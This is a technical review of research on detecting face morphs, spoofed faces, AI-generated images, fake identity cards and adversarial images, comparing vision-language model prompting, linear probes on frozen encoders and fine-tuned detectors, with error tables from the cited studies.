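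*Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment on detecting morphs made with unfamiliar software. Researchers trained an image classifier on every kind of morph in their collection except one, then tested it on the kind they had left out. Diffusion morphs were very hard to detect when they were left out of training.

*Fast-DiM* (2023) reports the same for a faster diffusion method, even though the detector had reached at least 98% accuracy on its training data. Morphs from FaceMorpher, a proprietary program, also evaded this detector unusually often, and *Fast-DiM* suggests that FaceMorpher's technique may have been unlike the others. If so, how unfamiliar the software is to the detector matters as much as how advanced it is.

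Later work also found that detectors trained on one type of morph can do poorly on others. *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer* (2025) compares several earlier detectors after training on one type of morph at a time. Some made no errors on one type of test morph but had error rates above 40% on another. In 2024, Colbois and Marcel studied how well detection transfers between landmark-based, GAN and diffusion morphs. According to a summary by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, Colbois and Marcel found that detectors tuned to one technique generalise poorly.

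Researchers have tried to solve this with large vision models, on the theory that a model trained on a huge variety of images will be less tied to one program's flaws. Ramachandra's R-FLoRA starts with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It leaves CLIP's own weights frozen but adds small trainable matrices to some of its later layers. In simplified form, a weight matrix W becomes

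W + g·AB

where A and B are the small matrices and g is a number between 0 and 1 that a tiny network calculates from the photo's Laplacian values. The strength of the adjustment therefore depends on the fine edges and texture in each photo. The detector also combines the Laplacian values for each patch with CLIP's representation of the same part of the face.

Ramachandra reports that R-FLoRA was more accurate than nine recent single-photo detectors on four datasets covering seven morphing techniques, and that it generalised better. Ramachandra added the Laplacian, a simple calculation on the pixels, because a frozen model's features don't always represent the traces of blending explicitly. It supplied evidence that was hard to get from the model's internal representations.

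### Asking a model whether a photo is a morph

A general-purpose model that accepts images can also be asked whether a photo is a morph. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tried this with 16 open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. The best, InternVL3-8B, had an average error (ACER) of 19.4% across four datasets, and the next two were at about 24%. Seven of the 16 had errors between 46% and 51%, which is close to guessing.

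These are the best results at each of their five levels of access:

| What the detector used | Model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | InternVL3-8B | 19.4% |
| Raw scores for 40 variants of "yes" and "no" | FaceLLM-8B | 8.0% |
| A linear probe on a frozen vision encoder | EVA-CLIP-8B | 5.0% |
| A retrained vision encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 3.7% |
| The answer of a model retrained on questions about morphs | MADLLM-8B | 2.9% |

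Much of the drop in error from 19.4% to 5.0% must be due to training on morphs rather than looking inside the model. The two figures come from different models, and the probe learned from labelled morphs while InternVL3-8B did not. Training a small network on the raw output scores already reduced the error to 8.0%, and the lowest error also came from an output, the answer of a retrained model.

Comparisons within one model are more informative, but their results are mixed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than guessing when asked (49.7%), but a linear probe on its vision encoder had an average error of 17.3%, so the encoder held evidence that the model's answers didn't use. In the InternVL family, however, a probe on the small InternViT-300M encoder had an error of 28.3%, worse than InternVL3-8B's plain answers.

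The probes were also fragile. A probe on InternViT-6B, a larger encoder, was trained on FFHQ, a varied collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr. It was almost perfect on two new datasets but had a 31% error on a third, FERET. These tests mostly changed the faces and cameras and kept the morphing software the same, so Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues caution against treating the results as evidence of robustness to new software. They also didn't test morphs that had been printed and scanned.

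Ramachandra and Li gave GPT-4o the trusted photo as well, and its errors varied a lot with the type of morph:

| Prompt | Landmark-based morphs missed | GAN morphs missed | Diffusion morphs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 85% | 45% | 80% |
| Best of 50 generated prompts | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Each type had only 40 morphs, so the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. All the models in these two studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

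### Is it the second photo or the type of features?

Unlike most single-photo detectors, differential detectors have a trusted second photo and usually use features from a network trained to recognise people. *MADPromptS* (2025) attributes differential detectors' higher accuracy to the additional information. Ngan and Grother attribute their consistency across morphing software to the use of identity information instead of image flaws. The distinction matters for detector design because a second photo might be of little use with the wrong features.

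A second photo doesn't by itself make detection reliable. Scherhag and colleagues' texture detectors had both photos and still did little better than guessing on one of their two databases. Wizwand lists a clearer example, in which two detectors compared suspect photos with trusted ones on FERET morphs made with StableMorph. At a threshold that missed 1% of morphs, the detector using MagFace's identity features falsely flagged 1.3% or 2.7% of genuine photos, depending on its training morphs. DifFoundMAD, which uses general-purpose vision features, falsely flagged 56% or 97%.

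This doesn't prove that identity features made the difference. The MagFace network's advantage might come from never having trained on morphs, while DifFoundMAD's fine-tuning could have taught its vision model the flaws of particular morphing programs.

Two simpler tests avoid that problem, because neither trains anything on morphs. Ramachandra and Li measured the cosine distance between the two photos' embeddings in three general-purpose vision models, with equal error rates of 10%, 15% and 23%. *Face Re-morphing* uses the same kind of measurement with face recognition networks. On morphs made from FRLL, a set of high-quality portraits, the plain match score had an equal error rate of 0.1% for the criminal and 0.5% for the accomplice. These lower rates don't establish that identity features work better, because the two tests used different photos. On the harder FEI Morph Version 2 dataset,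 the accomplice's rate was 15%, which is within the range of the general-purpose models.

Identity information from a single photo seems to be fragile as well. The detectors OrthoMAD and IDistill are designed to learn identity features from the suspect photo alone. In tests by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, the two detectors' average errors were 9% and 3% on the datasets they had trained on, but 35% and 26% on others. The average error of SelfMAD, which learns from artificially created blending flaws instead of real morphs, rose less, from 6.5% to 13%. OrthoMAD and IDistill trained on morphs, so they may have learned flaws left by the morphing software along with identity.

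The most likely explanation is that the two advantages depend on each other. A face matcher's features are useful because they show that two photos differ in identity, which requires both photos. With other features, the second photo may add little that still helps when the software is unfamiliar.

To test directly how much a detector uses the trusted live photo, researchers could replace that photo with a blank image or a picture of a stranger and keep the detector the same. Ramachandra and Li acknowledge that they didn't do this with GPT-4o, so they can't tell how much it used the live photo.

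## Do a vision model's features reveal spoofs that the model misses when asked?

A camera that films a printed photo or a phone screen also records traces of the paper or display, such as the printer's halftone dots or moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a grid of pixels. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, might detect these traces when asked whether a face is real. Its vision encoder might also contain evidence of a spoof that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

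Idiap, a Swiss research institute, published two benchmarks in 2026 that together test this. Lorenz, George and Marcel, in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained linear probes on 24 frozen encoders. The same three researchers, in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, asked nine vision-language models directly and retrained a small part of each of 32 encoders. Both benchmarks use four public datasets:

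| Dataset | Spoofs | Training frames | Test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | Prints, and videos replayed on a phone and a tablet | 3,196 | 2,398 |
| CASIA-FASD | Warped photos, cut photos and replays in varying light | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Replay-Attack | Prints and replays with a fixed display setup | 7,199 | 9,600 |
| OULU-NPU | Several kinds of print and replay, filmed with six phones | 24,000 | 12,000 |

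Lorenz and colleagues took up to 20 frames from each video and cropped them to the face. They set each detector's threshold on a separate development batch and measured the average error (ACER) on the test batch.

### The same encoders, asked and probed

The prompt told each model to decide whether the image was "bonafide or a presentation attack" and to give an authenticity score between 0 and 1, with no extra text. The nine models' average errors ranged from 35.3% for InternVL3-14B to 50.0%, which is chance, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, had an error of 37.8%, slightly worse than LLaVA-OneVision-7B's 36.6%.

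For three of the nine, the benchmarks also include probes on the same kind of encoder. These are the results for two of them:

| Method | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked | 49.9% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Its encoder, frozen, with a linear probe | 17.2% | 6.1% | 27.6% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| Its encoder after light retraining | 2.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
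| InternVL3-14B, asked | 38.4% | 14.4% | 48.8% | 39.6% | 35.3% |
| InternViT-300M, frozen, with a linear probe | 22.2% | 34.5% | 16.1% | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| InternViT-300M after light retraining | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 11.3% | 4.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were useless for detecting spoofs, but its encoder held evidence of them. The probe has about 3,600 weights and can only take a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, so those numbers must already have differed between spoofs and genuine faces. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the third model, showed the same pattern, with errors of 50.0% when asked, 16.1% with a frozen probe and 3.1% after light retraining.

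The InternVL result is less clear, because the probe did better on three datasets but the model's plain answers had less than half the probe's error on CASIA-FASD. The language part may have combined the encoder's features in a way that a linear probe can't. The two rows may also come from slightly different encoders, because Lorenz and colleagues probed a separately released version of InternViT-300M.

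InternViT-6B had the lowest average error of the 24 frozen encoders, at 1.6%. This isn't a fair comparison with the 35.3% error of InternVL3-14B's answers, because that model contains the 300-million-parameter encoder rather than the 6-billion-parameter one. The gap would reflect the difference between the two encoders more than the difference between a model's answers and its internal representations.

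### What light retraining changes

The light retraining uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Like R-FLoRA, it freezes the encoder's weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to some of the encoder's weight matrices. In CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, each of those weight matrices has 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers, while the two small matrices together have 12,288. Their product starts at zero, so training begins with the original encoder. Training adjusts the small matrices and the final linear classifier together.

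All 32 encoders did well after this treatment when training and test frames came from the same dataset, with average errors from 0.3% for CLIP ViT-B/32 to 5.1% for ViT-MSN-large. But the treatment retrains the encoder rather than only inspecting it, so a low error shows little about the original encoder.

Results after LoRA could be misleading about what a model already represents. A linear probe on ViT-MSN-base's frozen encoder had an error of 46.5%, close to guessing, but the error after LoRA was 2.9%. Either the retraining created the difference between spoofs and genuine faces, or it exposed a difference that a linear probe couldn't use. The relevant figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is therefore its 17.2% error before LoRA, not its 1.4% error afterward.

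The 17.2% may still understate how much information about spoofs the encoder contains, because the probes read only its final output. Traces of paper and screens are fine details, which tend to be easier to read before the final layers. Lorenz and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work.

### Was it a fair test?

As in the morph tests, the probe learned from labelled examples, while the model that was asked directly got none. A model might well represent moiré without connecting it to the phrase "presentation attack". Qwen2.5-VL-3B's error was 50.0% on every dataset, which is what a detector gets by putting every image on the same side of the threshold. That looks more like a failure to answer the question usefully than to represent the image.

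The prompt probably made this worse. It used two technical terms without explaining them and didn't let the model reason before giving a number. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues instead gave printed photos and screen replays as examples of an attack in their prompt. Ramachandra and Li found that a better prompt removed most of GPT-4o's missed morphs. The models that were prompted also ran with their weights compressed to four bits each, which may have made them somewhat less accurate.

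Labels don't fully explain the probes' performance, though. Probes trained on the same labelled frames had an average error of 1.6% with InternViT-6B's features and 45.2% with ViT-MSN-large's. A linear probe can succeed only if the encoder's features contain information that helps distinguish spoofs from genuine inputs.

A fair comparison would give an output-based method the same labelled frames and still judge it on its output alone. A researcher could put some of the frames in the prompt as examples, train a small classifier on the model's scores for "yes" and "no", or fine-tune the model to answer correctly. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues tried the classifier and fine-tuning on both spoofs and morphs. To fine-tune a model they call PADLLM, they used software to turn the dataset labels into questions, such as whether an access gate should reject the image. They mixed these with 87,636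 general questions and answers about faces so that the model would learn to describe faces as well as classify them.

The Idiap researchers report that their fine-tuned models matched or beat the best earlier detectors on unfamiliar datasets. On morphs, a fine-tuned model's answers had a lower error than any probe on a frozen encoder. The results are therefore good evidence that an encoder can hold information that a model's answers don't use before fine-tuning, but weak evidence that reading internals works better than using a fine-tuned model's answers.

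The two benchmarks also don't show where the failure occurs. The evidence might disappear between the encoder and the language part, or it might reach the language part's hidden states but not affect the answer. Probing those hidden states would help distinguish these cases, but neither benchmark does this.

### The errors return with a new dataset

The results so far come from tests in which the training and test frames belong to the same dataset. The people differ, but the cameras, lighting and spoofing equipment are much the same. An operator can't count on that. Lorenz and colleagues therefore also tested every probe on the three datasets it hadn't trained on. These are the errors for InternViT-6B:

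| Trained on | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 4.4% | 16.6% | 45.3% | 14.7% |
| CASIA-FASD | 28.1% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| Replay-Attack | 28.5% | 25.3% | 0.1% | 50.3% |
| OULU-NPU | 48.5% | 38.9% | 40.4% | 0.3% |

The average error was 1.6% on familiar datasets and 32.0% on unfamiliar ones, and it rose for every encoder. On unfamiliar datasets, the best frozen encoder, CLIP ViT-B/32, had an error of 31.6%, and the Qwen2.5-VL-7B encoder had 40.7%. Specialist spoof detectors did no better. The error of DeepPixBiS, a small network trained end to end on spoofs, rose from 3.4% on familiar datasets to 43.1% on unfamiliar ones.

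OULU-NPU is the largest of the four datasets and has the most varied cameras, but it was the worst one for InternViT-6B to learn from, so more frames and phones evidently don't guarantee a more general detector.

LoRA helped some encoders but not others. It cut CLIP ViT-B/32's error on unfamiliar datasets from 31.6% to 21.8%, but raised InternViT-6B's from 32.0% to 39.8%. The error of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder fell only from 40.7% to 36.0%. The lowest error after adaptation was still 19.8%, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's encoder. The choice of training data could matter more than the encoder. After adaptation on Replay-Attack, CLIP ViT-B/32 had an average error of about 10% on the other three datasets, compared with about 33% after adaptation on MSU-MFSD.

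Lorenz and colleagues explain the collapse with t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The images clustered mainly by dataset, and much less by whether they were genuine or fake. This was true both with the frozen encoders and after LoRA.

Clustering by dataset doesn't by itself doom a probe, however. Suppose that an encoder produces only two numbers, and that a probe reads the first one and flags anything above 1:

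| | Genuine face | Spoof | Probe's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 and 2 |
| New camera that shifts every picture | (3, 0) | (5, 0) | 3 and 5 |
| New kind of spoof with a different trace | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 and 0 |

With the new camera, the probe flags everything and its ACER is 50%. But the spoof still scores higher than the genuine face, so raising the threshold to 4 would fix this. No threshold would fix the error on the new kind of spoof, because the probe doesn't use the number that changed.

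ACER is the same in both cases, and it is the only error measure the benchmarks report for unfamiliar datasets. Some of the collapse may therefore be a threshold problem that a few labelled frames from the new camera could solve. But a misplaced threshold can't explain all of it, because it can raise ACER only as far as 50% if spoofs still tend to score higher than genuine faces. A probe trained on CASIA-FASD, using features from the frozen encoder ViT-MAE-base, had an ACER of 64.8% on Replay-Attack, which means it flagged a larger share of genuine faces than of spoofs.

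### Does training on several datasets solve it?

Each detector in the Idiap benchmarks was trained on only one dataset. Lorenz and colleagues say the gaps partly reflect this and the lack of spoof-specific training, and don't show an inherent limit of pretrained encoders.

Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, trained on three of the same datasets and tested on the fourth. Their best encoder was DINOv2 with registers, a model that learned from images without labels. The registers are extra tokens that stop the network from storing general information in patches of background, which would blur its record of fine local detail. Both research groups tested the base-sized version:

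| Training of DINOv2-base with registers | Datasets used for training | Average error on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen encoder | One | 40.9% |
| LoRA | One | 36.1% |
| All layers, with spoof-specific training | Two | 10.2% |
| All layers, with spoof-specific training | Three | 7.6% |

The two-dataset row is the average of two errors, 8.3% on CASIA-FASD and 12.1% on OULU-NPU, after training on both MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack. A frozen probe trained on MSU-MFSD or Replay-Attack alone had errors of 27–32% on CASIA-FASD and 40–51% on OULU-NPU.

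The spoof-specific training had three parts. The first used software to simulate the effects of printing and screens on genuine photos, then labelled the results as spoofs. The second pasted patches of genuine faces into spoofs and trained the network to tell the genuine patches from the spoofed ones. The third added a loss term that penalized mistakes on individual patches, with more weight on the patches the network attended to most.

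These additions seem to matter less than the rest. With three training datasets, Feng and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.963 without them and 0.977 with them. On MSU-MFSD, the AUROC fell slightly when they were added. Most of the improvement over the Idiap results must come from other differences, such as having more datasets and retraining every layer.

The later rows also look better because Feng and colleagues chose the threshold at the equal error point on the test data itself, which removes the problem of a new camera shifting every score. An operator who can't label data from the new camera couldn't set the threshold this way. Still, the high AUROC shows that the detector ranked most spoofs above most genuine faces on a dataset it had never seen.

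Results for another detector, FLIP, also suggest that more varied training data helps. FLIP fine-tunes CLIP using text descriptions. Lorenz and colleagues trained it on one dataset at a time, and its best version had an error of 22.9% on the other datasets. Feng and colleagues list a published error of 3.0% for FLIP after training on three datasets, although the two tests may have differed in other ways.

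They also list an error of 1.3% for I-FAS, which joins a CLIP encoder to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model and trains part of the combined system on spoofs. I-FAS comes close to providing the fair comparison that the direct questioning lacked, and its error was lower than that of Feng and colleagues' own vision-only detector. None of these successful systems is a probe on frozen features.

### Why fake images from new generators are easier

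Frozen features do generalize well in a closely related task, detecting AI-generated images. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained a linear probe on 162,000 images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and an equal number of real photos. They tested it on images from ten generators, nine of them absent from the training data, and on real photos from a different collection.

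The largest DINOv3 encoder, with 7 billion parameters, gave an average AUROC of 0.988 and a low of 0.922, for Adobe's Firefly. The choice of encoder mattered a lot, since OpenCLIP averaged only 0.849 and the base-sized DINOv3 0.896. The best detector also avoided the threshold problem fairly well, correctly classifying 97.9% of real photos even though they came from a new source.

To find out what the probe was responding to, Cozzolino and colleagues took 1,000 real photos, added noise to each in the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with, and had the generator remove it. This produced near-copies that showed the same scenes. Adding and removing even a modest amount of noise raised the probe's score sharply, long before the scene visibly changed, so the probe was not relying on mistakes such as deformed hands.

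Next they built hybrid images, taking the coarse structure (low frequencies, or slow changes in brightness and colour across the image) from the real photo and the fine detail from its copy, or the reverse. The detector's verdict depended mostly on the coarse structure. If the coarse structure came from the generator, the detector flagged the image even when the fine detail was real.

This helps explain why the detector tolerated resizing and JPEG compression, which mostly remove fine detail. It may also explain why it worked on new generators, if they all leave a similar coarse trace. But Cozzolino and colleagues ran this analysis on only two versions of Stable Diffusion, so they haven't shown that the other generators leave a similar trace.

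Spoofs have less in common with one another, because ink on paper and light from a phone screen are physically different, and each leaves a trace that depends on the camera, distance and lighting. The spoof datasets also provide less training data, with a few thousand to 24,000 frames, many of them near-duplicates from the same video, compared with 324,000 separate images for the generator test. Encoder size is a less likely explanation, because InternViT-6B and EVA-CLIP-8B are about as large as the best DINOv3 model and both did badly on unfamiliar spoof datasets.

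An experiment on fake identity cards separates the kind of trace from the camera. Pahor, Peer and colleagues, in *Less Learning, More Detection*, applied a simple classifier to frozen DINOv3 features of small patches from photos of Spanish identity cards. The fakes were prints, screens showing a card, and composites, which leave mismatched colour and texture at the edges of the card's fields. They then left one kind of fake out of training at a time, with the same phones and the same types of card throughout. These are the equal error rates:

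| Kind of fake | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 5.1% | 49.8% |
| Print | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| Screen | 2.2% | 17.9% |

These failures occurred because the classifier had not learned to use the traces left by the types of fake missing from its training data. A badly placed threshold can't explain them, because the equal error rate is measured at the threshold that balances the two kinds of error on the test data. A change of camera can't either, because the cameras were the same. Pahor and colleagues suspect that the classifier mistook unfamiliar prints for genuine cards because the two have similar textures.

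FakeIDet2, an earlier detector with more trained parts, also did no better than guessing on composites it hadn't trained on, so frozen features weren't always the cause of failure. But its error on unfamiliar prints was only 6.8%, so in that case further training produced a detector that generalized better than the simple classifier.

Pahor and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 4.7% on fakes from a collection of Korean cards and 18.1% on fakes from a set of mock cards from several countries. Both figures probably understate the detector's error. Neither collection has genuine official cards, so the genuine examples came from the original Spanish dataset, and a detector that flagged any unfamiliar card or camera would have done well.

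The identity card results fit the idea that frozen features work on a new fake when it leaves a trace similar to one in the training data. Diffusion generators may leave similar traces because they work in similar ways, but a new camera or a new kind of spoof often leaves a different one.

### Can a face matcher's own features reveal spoofs?

These tests used encoders from general-purpose models, not from the face matcher that a spoofer is trying to fool. Matchers are trained to ignore differences between pictures of the same person, which should make their embeddings poor evidence of a spoof.

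Al-Refai and Nandakumar measured this loss in *A Unified Model for Face Matching and Presentation Attack Detection*. They first trained a spoof detector on the final summary vector of a 12-layer network that had been trained on ordinary images. The detector's average classification error rate (ACER) was 1.3%. They then retrained the network to match faces, using photos of 10,575 people, and trained a new spoof detector on the same vector. The new detector's ACER was 5.3%.

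Matching had therefore made spoofs harder to detect from the final vector, but detection was still far from impossible. The earlier layers kept more of the evidence. When the same small neural network, rather than a linear probe, classified the matcher's patch vectors from each layer, the error was 0.9% at the fifth layer and 4.2% at the twelfth. Al-Refai and Nandakumar think that spoof detection needs fine texture, which the early and middle layers preserve, while matching needs the overall appearance of the face.

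Conversely, training the whole network to detect spoofs left it with 66% accuracy on a standard face-matching test, compared with 99% for the network trained to match faces. A detector on the middle layers of a frozen matcher avoids this conflict because it leaves the matcher unchanged. It also reuses calculations the matcher already has to do.

These low errors come from a single dataset, with kinds of spoof seen in training. On another dataset, Al-Refai and Nandakumar left one kind of attack out of training at a time and tested on it. The detector on the matcher's middle layers had an error of 0.8% on paper masks, but 38% on makeup and 50% on glasses. Its average error was 17%, compared with 12% for the same detector on the network before it was trained to match faces.

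Makeup is a special case because wearing it is normal. A detector that looks for makeup in a single photo would flag many honest users. Makeup is suspicious when it makes the wearer look like someone else, so a detector needs a trusted photo of the person the user claims to be.

Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020), in *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, used the same method that works for morphs, a support vector machine trained on the difference between two embeddings. There were too few real makeup attacks to train on, so they made artificial ones with software that warped one person's face to the shape of another's and then copied over the other person's makeup. On real attacks taken from online makeup tutorials, the detector had an equal error rate of 0.7%.

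The match score alone might have done nearly as well. Rathgeb and colleagues also tested the attacks on a commercial matcher. At a strict threshold (a false match rate of 0.01%), the matcher accepted 2.1% of the attacks and rejected fewer than 0.1% of genuine users. A makeup detector based on that match score would therefore have had an equal error rate of at most 2.1%. The two tests used different matchers and partly different genuine photos, so they don't show how much the embedding adds. Most of these makeup artists didn't look enough like their targets to fool a good matcher.

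## Do a classifier's hidden layers give away adversarial images?

An adversarial image differs from a genuine one by changes that most people can't see. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a typical experiment lets the attacker change each value by up to 8. The image has no halftone dots or doubled edges for a detector to find. But the attacker has tuned the changes to fool a particular network, so that network's layers are a natural place to look for traces. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), most detectors of adversarial images rely on a score learned or calculated from the classifier's internal response. These detectors therefore test the value of reading the attacked model's internals more directly than most spoof detectors do.

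### How a wrong label can look right

An image classifier's last layer computes a score for each class by summing the previous layer's features, using a different set of weights for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence in its label.

Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs has only two features before its last layer. Cat images average (2, 0) and dog images average (−2, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The network's confidence that an image shows a cat is sigmoid(4 × first feature).

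| Image | Features | Confidence in "cat" | Ordinary distance from the average cat | Squared distance, adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (2, 0) | 99.97% | 0 | 0 |
| Unusual but genuine cat | (4, 0) | over 99.99% | 2 | 4 |
| Altered photo of a dog | (2, 2) | 99.97% | 2 | 16 |

The altered dog gets the same confidence as a typical cat because the last layer ignores the second feature. The image's value for that feature is four standard deviations from the average for either animal, so a detector that reads both features can flag it. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about real networks, which can give high confidence to abnormal inputs far from the boundary between classes.

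*Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives another reason to inspect hidden layers. A face and its altered copy end up with different final features, so their representations must also diverge in earlier layers. The proposed detector compares an image's representation at each layer with the average for genuine images, and flags the image if the differences are large.

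But the detector doesn't have the original photo for comparison. It has to distinguish the altered copy from genuine images in general, and a copy can differ from its original yet still resemble other genuine images. An image is adversarial if a small change makes the classifier mislabel it, which doesn't require unusual features. If the attacker had moved the dog to (2, 0) instead of (2, 2), it would have looked like a typical cat at that layer.

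### Measuring distance from the class averages

Lee and colleagues' detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the adjusted distance in the table's last column. It works in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features f at several layers.
2. At each layer, calculate the average features μ_c for each class c. Also calculate one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
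3. Give a new image the score M(x) = max_c [−(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]. This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average, so a very negative score is suspicious.
4. Add up the scores from all the layers, using weights that logistic regression learns from examples of genuine and adversarial images.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little, so the altered dog scores −16 and the unusual cat only −4, although both are two units from the average cat. Before the final scoring, the method also adjusts each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which helps separate normal images from abnormal ones.

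The choice of distance has some theoretical support. If each class's features form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape, then the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities don't guarantee that the features form such clouds, so Lee and colleagues checked this indirectly. They assigned each image to the nearest class average by this distance and found that the results were about as accurate as the network's own labels.

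### Measuring how neighbours spread out

A different approach uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an image's neighbours are arranged. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours found if points lie evenly along a line, and quadruples it if they lie evenly on a flat surface. The dimension is the logarithm of the growth in neighbours divided by the logarithm of the growth in radius, so the surface has dimension ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. A point's LID is this figure for its immediate surroundings.

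Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest genuine images:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k)]

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7. The estimate rises to about 8.5 if the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, because they are closer to equal, as the distances to most neighbours are in a high-dimensional space.

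Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have a higher LID. Genuine images occupy only a relatively low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images. An attacker can alter every pixel, so the altered image is likely to fall slightly outside that part, and its neighbours then tend to come from several different groups.

The detector calculates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at each layer, using 20 or 30 neighbours from a batch of 100 genuine images, and passes the results to logistic regression. Its training data also include images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes, labelled as harmless. In a sample from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, noisy and clean images had similar LID scores, while adversarial ones scored much higher. The detector was evidently responding to more than the size of the change.

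### The original results

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on two kinds of network, three datasets and four attacks. FGSM alters an image in one step, while BIM takes many smaller steps. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (CW) search for very small changes that still produce a wrong label. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | LID, trained on the same attack | Mahalanobis, trained on the same attack | LID, trained only on FGSM | Mahalanobis, trained only on FGSM |
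|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| CW | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

These were strong results for 2018, and the Mahalanobis detector detected unfamiliar attacks fairly well. DeepFool was the main exception. When that attack was unfamiliar, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 across the six combinations of network and dataset.

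LID's detection results depended heavily on the setup. Ma and colleagues, using a smaller network, had reported an AUROC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10 for an optimisation-based, CW-type attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective on adversarial images made with a different network from the target. Such images can still fool the target, so an image can be misclassified without having an unusual LID.

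Detectors based on uncertainty could fail even worse. One that Ma and colleagues tested switches off random parts of the network and measures how much its prediction changes. After training on one-step attacks, it had an AUROC of 0.03 on a version of BIM that runs for a fixed 50 steps, which means it almost always ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than genuine ones. The detector had learned to treat unsteady predictions as a sign of attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that the extra steps pushed these images well past the class boundary, where the network's predictions were steadier than usual.

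The two methods differed in which layers were more useful. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often gave better scores than the final features. On Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LID did no better than guessing at most of the early layers and worked best at the softmax layer, which outputs the network's class probabilities. Part of LID's success therefore came from comparing the whole set of output probabilities with those of genuine images, instead of looking only at the highest one.

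### Simplifying the image and checking again

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compare the classifier's predictions on the original image with its predictions on simplified copies, without using the hidden layers. One way to simplify an image is to use fewer shades of each colour. Another is median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small surrounding patch. A third is to average similar patches from different parts of the picture.

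If g(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, the score for each simplified copy is

score = ‖g(x) − g(simplified x)‖₁

which means the sum of the absolute differences across all classes. It ranges from 0 to 2. If the probabilities for cat and dog go from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.15, 0.85), the score is 1.6. If they go from (0.97, 0.03) to (0.93, 0.07), it is 0.08. The detector takes the highest score from several kinds of simplification and flags the image if this exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only genuine images, unlike the final step of the Mahalanobis and LID detectors, which learns from examples of attacks.

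Xu and colleagues tested the method with eleven attacks:

| Dataset | Successful adversarial images caught | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet (larger photos) | 86% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

The averages hide the detector's weakness against some attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 98% of images from every version of the CW attack, but only 21% of FGSM images and 55% of BIM images. Xu and colleagues suspect that these older, cruder attacks make larger changes, which remain after the simplification. The Mahalanobis detector showed the opposite pattern, scoring almost perfectly on FGSM but lower on the subtler attacks. The two detectors seem to miss different attacks, but the experiments used different networks and attack settings, so they can't show which method is better overall.

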